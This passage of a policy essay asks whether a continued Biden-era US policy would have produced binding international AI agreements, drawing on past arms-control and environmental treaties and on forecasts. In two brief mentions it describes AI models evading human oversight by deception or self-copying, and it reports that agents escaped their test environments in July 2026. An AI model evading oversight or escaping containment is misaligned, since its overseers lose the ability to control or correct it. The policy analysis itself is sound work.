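Congress can agree to ban a use of AI that few respectable people want to defend. In 2025, both parties supported a law that made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so Republicans were not united against regulation.

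Members of Congress have been much slower to regulate the most advanced systems. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

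Three proposals dealt with the most advanced models, and none had become law by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version had Republican sponsors and focused on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill had no formal Republican backer.
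- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of their development.

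The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a red line. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. If Congress passed it, a president could offer other countries a ban that American companies already had to obey, much as Biden did with the Kigali Amendment. Without such a law, senators would have to accept an international obligation that Congress had not already put into US law.

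Trump's opposition to regulation makes Congress's record since January 2025 a poor guide to what it would have done under Harris. Some Republicans who deferred to Trump might have supported regulation, while others would have opposed anything Harris proposed. But Congress passed no law on the most advanced models under Biden either, even after a bipartisan group of senators led by the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, produced a "roadmap" for AI policy in May 2024.

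For a treaty that restricted what AI companies could build, the pessimist's invented 30% chance of ratification therefore seems more realistic than the optimist's 70%. A binding promise about nuclear launch decisions might not have needed a Senate vote.

### Nixon, Reagan and two successful bans

The historical cases that help show whether a new president decides a treaty's fate are famous mostly because something dramatic happened, and hardly anyone remembers the treaties that a new administration quietly kept. Presidents also tend not to submit treaties that they expect the Senate to reject, so the recorded votes probably understate the Senate's resistance. We can use half a dozen cases from different decades to suggest how a change of president might matter, but not to estimate how often it does.

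Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required him to, and supported a British proposal for an international ban. The Soviet Union agreed to a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 0 in December 1974, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*. Nixon had resigned by then, and Gerald Ford was president.

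The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties. However, it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. Nixon had given up relatively little by renouncing biological weapons, because his officials thought that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. American leadership helped to create a ban on a technology that, like AI, has many peaceful uses and is hard to monitor, but it did not make the Soviet Union comply.

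Reagan's support for the Montreal Protocol is more surprising, since he disliked regulation and some of his officials opposed the agreement. The US had banned most aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, and American companies preferred international rules to further restrictions that applied only to them. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 in 1988. Later presidents from both parties accepted stricter versions, and every member of the UN eventually joined.

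The protocol resembles a possible AI agreement in that a few large companies made most of a valuable product and scientists warned of a danger that most people could not see. But chlorofluorocarbons are easy to define and scientists can measure them in the air, while nobody can yet measure dangerous AI behaviour so reliably. Reagan's example shows that a president generally hostile to regulation may still accept a ban when scientists and industry both support it.

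### The Law of the Sea and the Kyoto Protocol

Reagan also reversed US policy on the law of the sea. Governments had been negotiating a convention since 1973 and expected to finish it in 1981. Weeks after taking office, his administration stopped to review the draft. It objected to the rules for mining the deep seabed, which would have put an international authority in charge and required companies to share technology with developing countries.

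The other governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea over American objections. They had hoped to do so by consensus, but in April 1982 the United States demanded a vote and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Governments later rewrote the seabed mining rules to meet most of the American objections, and the convention entered into force in 1994. It now binds China, Russia and most other coastal countries.

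Clinton sent the revised agreement to the Senate, and George W. Bush and Obama also supported it, but it never got a floor vote. In December 2012, the Council for a Livable World listed it among the treaties that had little chance after the defeat of the disabilities convention. The three presidents could not undo the US exit that the 1981 change of president had caused. Like AI, the mining dispute involved a new technology controlled by companies from a few rich countries, and poorer countries wanted a share of it. Unlike a ban on dangerous AI, most of the convention's other rules gave each member immediate benefits, such as control of its coastal waters.

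The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a weaker example of a president deciding a treaty's fate, because the Senate had objected to such terms before George W. Bush took office. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol set no limits for China or India. Clinton's administration signed it anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and Bush rejected it in March 2001, two months after succeeding Clinton.

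Kyoto entered into force in 2005, but it did not limit emissions in the two largest emitting countries, because the United States stayed out and China had joined without a limit. An AI agreement without American and Chinese limits would have a similar gap. Senators would also make the same complaint, that the United States was holding back its own industry while China's carried on.

Critics saw a pattern in Bush's decisions. Frontline's *Verification woes* describes his administration's "increasing allergy to multilateral treaties", citing Kyoto, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the proposed protocol on biological weapons. The change of president probably mattered most for the protocol.

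### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The protocol would have added declarations and inspections to the 1972 convention. George H. W. Bush's administration had blocked negotiations in 1991 because it doubted that international inspectors could verify a ban on biological weapons. Clinton's officials shared the doubt but thought that greater openness would still deter some cheating. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) calls this shift in policy a "sea change". Governments agreed in 1994 to negotiate and began the next year, partly because the United States had changed presidents.

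Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001. He describes a negotiation in which governments had incompatible goals and any of them could block an agreement. Russia proposed definitions and permitted quantities of germs that he suspected would have protected illegal work. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken export controls. Many developing countries were more interested in technical assistance than in inspections.

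The American government was divided too. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who supported the protocol, agrees with Ward about this. She writes in *Allergic Reaction* that Clinton repeatedly called for a quick agreement but left the details to mid-level officials who spent six years in virtual deadlock.

On 30 March 2001, the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare the laboratories and factories that could be most useful for making biological weapons. Inspectors would have visited some at random, asked for clarification about doubtful cases and investigated accusations. American negotiators sat through the spring session in silence while George W. Bush's administration reviewed the policy.

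On 25 July, Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, his main reasons were that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at suspicious sites abroad, and that their visits could expose American trade secrets and defensive research. Most other governments saw no point in continuing without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

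#### Would Gore have accepted the protocol?

Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Clinton's administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy at Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) quotes an unnamed official who insisted that the objections were "precisely the same concerns" that Clinton's officials had raised.

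But Mahley had told Congress in September 2000, under Clinton, that the effect of inspections on American facilities "should be manageable" and that inspections in other countries had real value. The judgement that the objections outweighed the benefits therefore seems to have been new, though the objections themselves may have been old. Rosenberg adds that American negotiators had weakened the text themselves, for instance by insisting that inspectors could not take samples on ordinary visits, and that officials then complained it was weak. Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, would therefore probably have kept negotiating if he had won the 2000 election.

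#### Would other governments have agreed?

Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Iran would not agree to a protocol until negotiators settled the dispute over export controls, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. On 4 May, a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to an earlier draft full of unresolved disagreements. In Ward's view, Western governments would have had to accept a harmful protocol or walk away.

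Others were more optimistic. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the spring session ended with applause and "some sense of accomplishment". Ward had left the delegation before Tóth presented his text. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol that summer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because governments that disliked the text could safely support it once they knew Washington would reject it. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake", but they also could not observe what China or Iran would have done at the end of the negotiations.

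Outcomes other than Ward's two were possible. Ward acknowledges that negotiators had finished the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties after a chairman proposed a similar compromise. When India blocked the test ban under a consensus rule in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Supporters of the biological weapons protocol could have tried the same, although the countries they most wanted to inspect might then have stayed out.

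The Senate would have been a further obstacle. It had rejected the test ban less than two years before Mahley's announcement, and drug and biotechnology companies were worried about inspections. So the change of president may well be the reason no protocol was adopted, but the United States probably would not have been bound by one under either president.

Nothing replaced the protocol. Obama's administration announced in 2009 that it would not revive the negotiations, which suggests that some Democrats shared Republicans' doubts. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, regard the past two decades as wasted.

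The biological weapons negotiations resemble AI more closely than any of the other cases. Inspectors would have had to examine private companies with valuable secrets, and the same equipment could be used for peaceful or dangerous purposes. Rivals suspected one another of cheating, and poorer countries worried about losing access to technology. But by July 2001, biological weapons had been illegal for 26 years and diplomats had a complete draft of the inspection rules. Bush stopped a negotiation near its end, whereas Trump took office before negotiations on an AI ban had begun, so it is much easier to argue that Gore would have obtained an agreement than that Harris would have.

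### The landmine treaty

Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines agreed on a treaty without the United States. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only limited restrictions in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere, which they finished within a year. Clinton wanted exceptions, notably for the defence of South Korea, and refused to sign when the others would not grant them. He was president throughout, so a change of president does not explain why the United States stayed out.

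The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force in 1999 and has about 160 parties, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Some countries outside it still reduced their use of landmines. The treaty's influence weakened when the fear of war returned. Biden agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since withdrawn from it.

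A country that clears its own minefields makes its people safer even if the United States keeps its mines. The mine ban treaty is therefore a good model for bans on uses such as social scoring, but not for a ban on building self-replicating AI, which would need American participation.

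## Which agreements a continued Biden-era policy might have produced

Governments could have agreed on many things without banning anything. Many people who doubt that a President Harris would have obtained a treaty still think that the 2025 change in US policy prevented a lot of useful cooperation. This view is fairly sound, although the failure to agree on risk thresholds, one of the bigger losses, began with French choices in 2024.

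The table lists six possible agreements, ordered roughly from least to most demanding for governments. The last column gives the chance that governments would have concluded each by the end of 2026 if Harris had won and US policy had continued in the direction already visible in January 2025. These are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could put the first four 20 percentage points higher or lower.

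| Possible agreement | What existed in January 2025 | What remained, and who had to consent | What happened by December 2026 | Chance under continued policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More signatories to voluntary declarations | 58 endorsements of the US declaration on military AI; 63 supporters of the Seoul "Blueprint" | Signatures, from each government separately | The US stopped endorsing such texts; about 35 countries endorsed the latest one | 90% |
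| Shared risk thresholds for advanced AI | A promise by 27 countries and the EU to work on them | The thresholds themselves; those governments, and preferably China | No shared thresholds; companies set their own | 40% |
| Pledge of human control over nuclear weapons by the five main nuclear powers | American, British and French commitments; the Biden–Xi statement | A common text; above all, Russia | No five-power pledge; a spoken understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI | 15% |
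| US–China incident channel | One round of talks on AI | What to report and to whom; China | Agreed in September 2026, with details still missing | 65% |
| Narrow binding prohibition | No negotiations | An offer, a text, ratification or its equivalent; at least one other state | None | 5–10% |
| General treaty on advanced AI | No official proposal | Everything; the US, China, probably the Senate | None | Under 1% |

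The declarations would almost certainly have kept gaining signatories, because American diplomats were good at collecting signatures and had meetings planned for 2025. China would probably have stayed out of the American declaration, and the new signatories would mostly have been countries with little advanced military AI.

### The risk thresholds promised at Seoul

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which an AI model becomes too dangerous without special safeguards. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, issued on 22 May 2024, gives two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval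 or permission". The second example is very close to one of the red lines that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later suggested.

But a company with good enough safeguards could still release a model that crossed this kind of threshold, because the ministers wanted to identify the point at which the risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations".

The ministers in Seoul wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, campaigners and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would have arrived in Paris only with proposals to discuss. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* used firmer wording, stating that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".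 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that day that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

At the same summit, AI companies separately promised that each would set its own thresholds for risks it considered "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). According to a British explanation quoted in The Independent, companies would decide when not to release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

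#### The work done before Paris

The companies did most of what they had promised. Several published or revised their safety policies in the weeks before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praises new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and asks why Mistral, the leading French developer, had none.

Governments did much less. The OECD consulted the public on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024, and the safety institutes issued a joint statement on assessing risk that November, but neither set a threshold. In *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*, the Brussels think tank CFG urged the countries attending to "jointly take first steps" towards standard international thresholds. CFG thought they could learn from civil nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long had to decide how much risk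 is acceptable. The call for first steps suggests that governments were not yet close to agreement.

#### French choices before January 2025

France had decided to change the subject of the summit well before the American election. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that France renamed the event the "AI Action Summit" when it won the right to host it. The ministers in Seoul already used that name, so France must have chosen it by 22 May 2024, almost eight months before Trump took office. "Action" meant getting people to use AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about the technology rather than concern about safety.

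The programme reflected this. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the organisers included no follow-up with the companies that had promised safety policies in time for Paris, and gave little prominence to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 scientists summarised the evidence on risk. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* adds that the report ended up at a side event and that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". In Transformer's view, Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely".

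These are hostile accounts by people who cared about the earlier agenda. The French government could answer that most countries wanted to hear about jobs, investment and access to AI. But the closing statement supports the critics. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* notes that the 799-word statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with the measures from earlier summits.

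#### American choices after January 2025

Trump's officials had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. They refused to sign the statement and Vance attacked regulation, but the proposals on thresholds were due before the summit, and nobody had produced them. The organisers must also have planned most of such a large meeting before Trump took office. The Atlantic Council thought the Bletchley agreement had broken down in Paris and linked the change to an American preference for leadership over partnership. That fairly describes the argument over signatures, but it does not explain why the threshold proposals were missing.

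The French might have weakened the statement in January in the hope that the US would sign it. Even if they did, the Biden administration had published no proposals of its own in the eight months since Seoul.

#### A second attempt

The change in US policy mattered more for later agreements. A Harris administration could have tried again at the Delhi summit in February 2026, with help from the network of safety institutes. By then, officials would also have had practical examples to work from. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI took a similar step that July. Governments could have adopted a common version of the companies' tests for this risk without asking them to change much.

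A shared threshold for biological weapons therefore seems achievable under a continued policy. A threshold for self-replication would have been harder to agree on, because testers would have had to settle how much help a system could receive and still count as copying itself autonomously. India, the next host, was also more interested in spreading the benefits of AI than in thresholds. The 27 governments had already missed one deadline and could easily have missed another. For these reasons, the table gives shared thresholds only a 40% chance.

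The need for shared thresholds remains. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose their own. The governments that called in September 2026 for mandatory testing will have to decide what result counts as a failure, much the same question ministers raised in Seoul.

### A wider nuclear pledge

The obvious extensions of the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima were to include the other nuclear powers and to cover AI elsewhere in the nuclear command system, such as in communications. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes such uses from the decision to use the weapons.

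The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit, "ideally" in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from these states could also discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop a command system from carrying out AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

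Britain and France had already made the basic promise, so Russia was the main obstacle. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, the analyst Alex Brideau suggests that Moscow might withhold a pledge even if it had no plan to give AI such a role, because it would rather include the issue in wider negotiations with Washington. A Harris administration that continued to arm Ukraine would have struggled to change that. It might have persuaded China to join the United States, Britain and France in a statement, but this would have added little to what the four had already said.

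Even before Trump returned to office, Washington was not certain to continue this work. Five days after the Lima meeting, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (2024) warned that a formal agreement was not guaranteed to follow. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, later suggested building on the statement with an official US–Chinese dialogue on military AI in general.

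Trump and Xi went some way in that direction at Shenzhen in November 2026, but probably not as far as the headlines implied. AsiaOne reports that Bessent, in the interview where he announced their understanding, also spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation", so it may not cover smaller decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The change in US policy therefore seems to have prevented little progress on this item, since Biden's successor would have needed Russia to get much further, and Trump obtained something from China anyway.

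### The incident channel with China

The only agreement in the table that has come into existence since January 2025 is a channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI accidents. The two governments described it in almost identical sentences in September 2026, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call it an incident line in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

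Harris's officials would have had an easier start because they could have built on the 2024 Geneva meeting, but they would also have faced Biden's difficulties. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and Harris would presumably have continued those sales. But an incident channel would require very little of either government, and each would like to know if the other has lost control of something dangerous. The two governments would more likely than not have set one up by the end of 2026, perhaps a year before Trump and Xi did.

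Export controls would not necessarily have prevented an agreement with China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days later, and Bessent still returned with the two leaders' understanding on military AI.

### Would one narrow ban have become binding?

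The best candidate for a binding red line was the nuclear promise between the United States and China, since it was already American policy and might not have needed a Senate vote. If a Harris administration had a 20% chance of proposing to make it binding, China had a 35% chance of accepting, and the two countries then had an 80% chance of finishing by the end of 2026, the overall chance of a binding agreement by that date would have been just under 6%.

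The 20% is low because Biden's officials asked only for a statement. The 35% is a guess about a government that accepted the principle but had walked out of arms control talks four months earlier. A more optimistic reader could double both figures and get about 22%. Keeping the 35% but treating an American offer as certain would still give only 28%. Other states might also have concluded a narrow treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, but they could do that under Trump as well.

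A general treaty was much further away. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving current, safe uses of AI available. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust one another. Neither Biden's officials nor Harris's campaign proposed anything like this. Such a treaty would have required an American president to reverse the policy of staying ahead in AI, persuade Xi to do the same, and get Congress to restrict some of the country's most valuable companies within two years.

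### What forecasters expected before and after the election

Forecasts from before and after the November 2024 election offer a partial check on these judgements. No expert survey seems to have used the same question about an AI treaty both before and after the election, but Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, has two questions that come close.

The Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* opened in March 2024 and covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A companion question is whether the two countries will have signed such a treaty, which is easier because they could sign it without ratifying it.

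| Question and date | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are parties, October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Both are parties, 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Both are parties, later in 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Both have signed, December 2024 | 35% | 58% |
| Both have signed, 2025 | 26% | 40% |

The samples are very small. About 19 people had answered the question about signing when the figure was 35%. In the later 2025 figures from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 26 people had answered that question and 22 had answered the one about becoming parties.

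The forecast probability of becoming parties fell from 20% in October 2024 to 19% in the first 2025 figures and later to 16%. This drop understates the election's effect because the race was about even in October 2024, so the 20% was already an average of what forecasters expected under Trump and under Harris. If they gave each candidate a 50% chance, and if 16% was their true estimate under Trump, they must have expected about 24% under Harris. By Pearl's measure, the probability that the change in US policy was necessary for the failure would then be about 10%.

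The same arithmetic gives a 44% chance of signing by 2030 under Harris and a probability of necessity of 24%. It assumes that the December figure reflects opinions from before the election, which is uncertain. For signing by 2035, it gives 76% under Harris and a probability of necessity of 60%, which would make the change in US policy decisive for that date. The 2035 result is hard to believe, because voters will choose a president twice before then, so the 2024 election should matter less by 2035 than by 2030. The result may instead reflect greater pessimism among the seven or so new forecasters than among the first 19.

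Forecasts that barely move are also ambiguous, because forecasters may have thought the president made little difference or may not have returned to update their answers. All of these figures also overstate the chance of a red line, since a treaty that only monitored AI development would count.

Forecasters have given lower odds to more specific agreements. In 2026, 110 people on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. In 2025, 48 people also gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. Neither figure shows a decline from the 20% above, because the questions are different.

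The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, has surveyed about 350 experts. In CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, they were asked who would probably be behind a binding framework if one emerged. The most common answer was the United States and China, through a bilateral agreement, which CFR calls "a dim prospect". More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the likeliest trigger for change. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53% said that a conflict between the two countries would fragment AI governance.

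A single survey cannot show whether the election changed anyone's mind. But these experts seem to think relations with China and a shared scare matter more than steady diplomacy, which fits the low chances in the last two rows of the table of agreements.

### Did the lost time matter?

People who regret the 2025 policy change can accept all of this and still argue that it wasted time. Officials need years to learn whom to trust, agree on definitions and build laboratories that can test AI models, so governments cannot do this quickly after an accident.

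The ban on most nuclear tests is a good example. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions, and diplomats then negotiated on and off for five years with little success. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, they agreed in less than ten months to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how to verify a ban on those. Without the earlier work, they would probably have been too slow to reach an agreement before the fear faded.

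The change in policy caused a similar loss on AI, mainly in contacts with China. If Harris's officials had arranged a second round of talks in the spring of 2025, they would have been about a year and a half ahead of Bessent. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026, American officials could then have had a channel for telling Beijing what had happened and what they did not yet know. Kelly and colleagues make the general case for such communication in their paper's title.

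A year and a half of talks starting in 2025 might have achieved less than one would expect, though. Neither side had Mythos to worry about yet, and the 2024 meeting had shown that the two governments had little to say to each other when they were not afraid. Some dialogue also continued outside government. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have worked together on AI and security since October 2019, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) comes from CISS, the Tsinghua centre involved. These scholars cannot commit their governments to anything, but they preserved some shared vocabulary and personal contacts through two changes of president.

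The policy change therefore seems to have delayed agreements more than it hastened the end of efforts that would have failed anyway. Trump did not permanently close the route to an incident channel, since his own officials reopened it. The strongest case for hastening is the risk thresholds. If a second attempt to agree on them at Delhi would have failed, the change ended that effort about a year early. If it would have succeeded, the change prevented a useful agreement, though not a ban.

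Fear of AI explains other governments' growing demand for stronger limits better than anger at Washington does, although some people credit the 2025 change in US policy with provoking it. The demand grew mostly in 2026. In February 2025, when Vance had just rebuked them, more than 60 countries signed a statement in Paris with almost nothing in it about dangerous models. By September 2026, after Mythos and the escaped agents, 21 countries wanted mandatory testing. A Harris administration would have felt the same fear. Resentment may have helped slightly, for instance by making governments less inclined to wait for the US to lead, but they still could not test an American model before its release unless the company or the US government let them.
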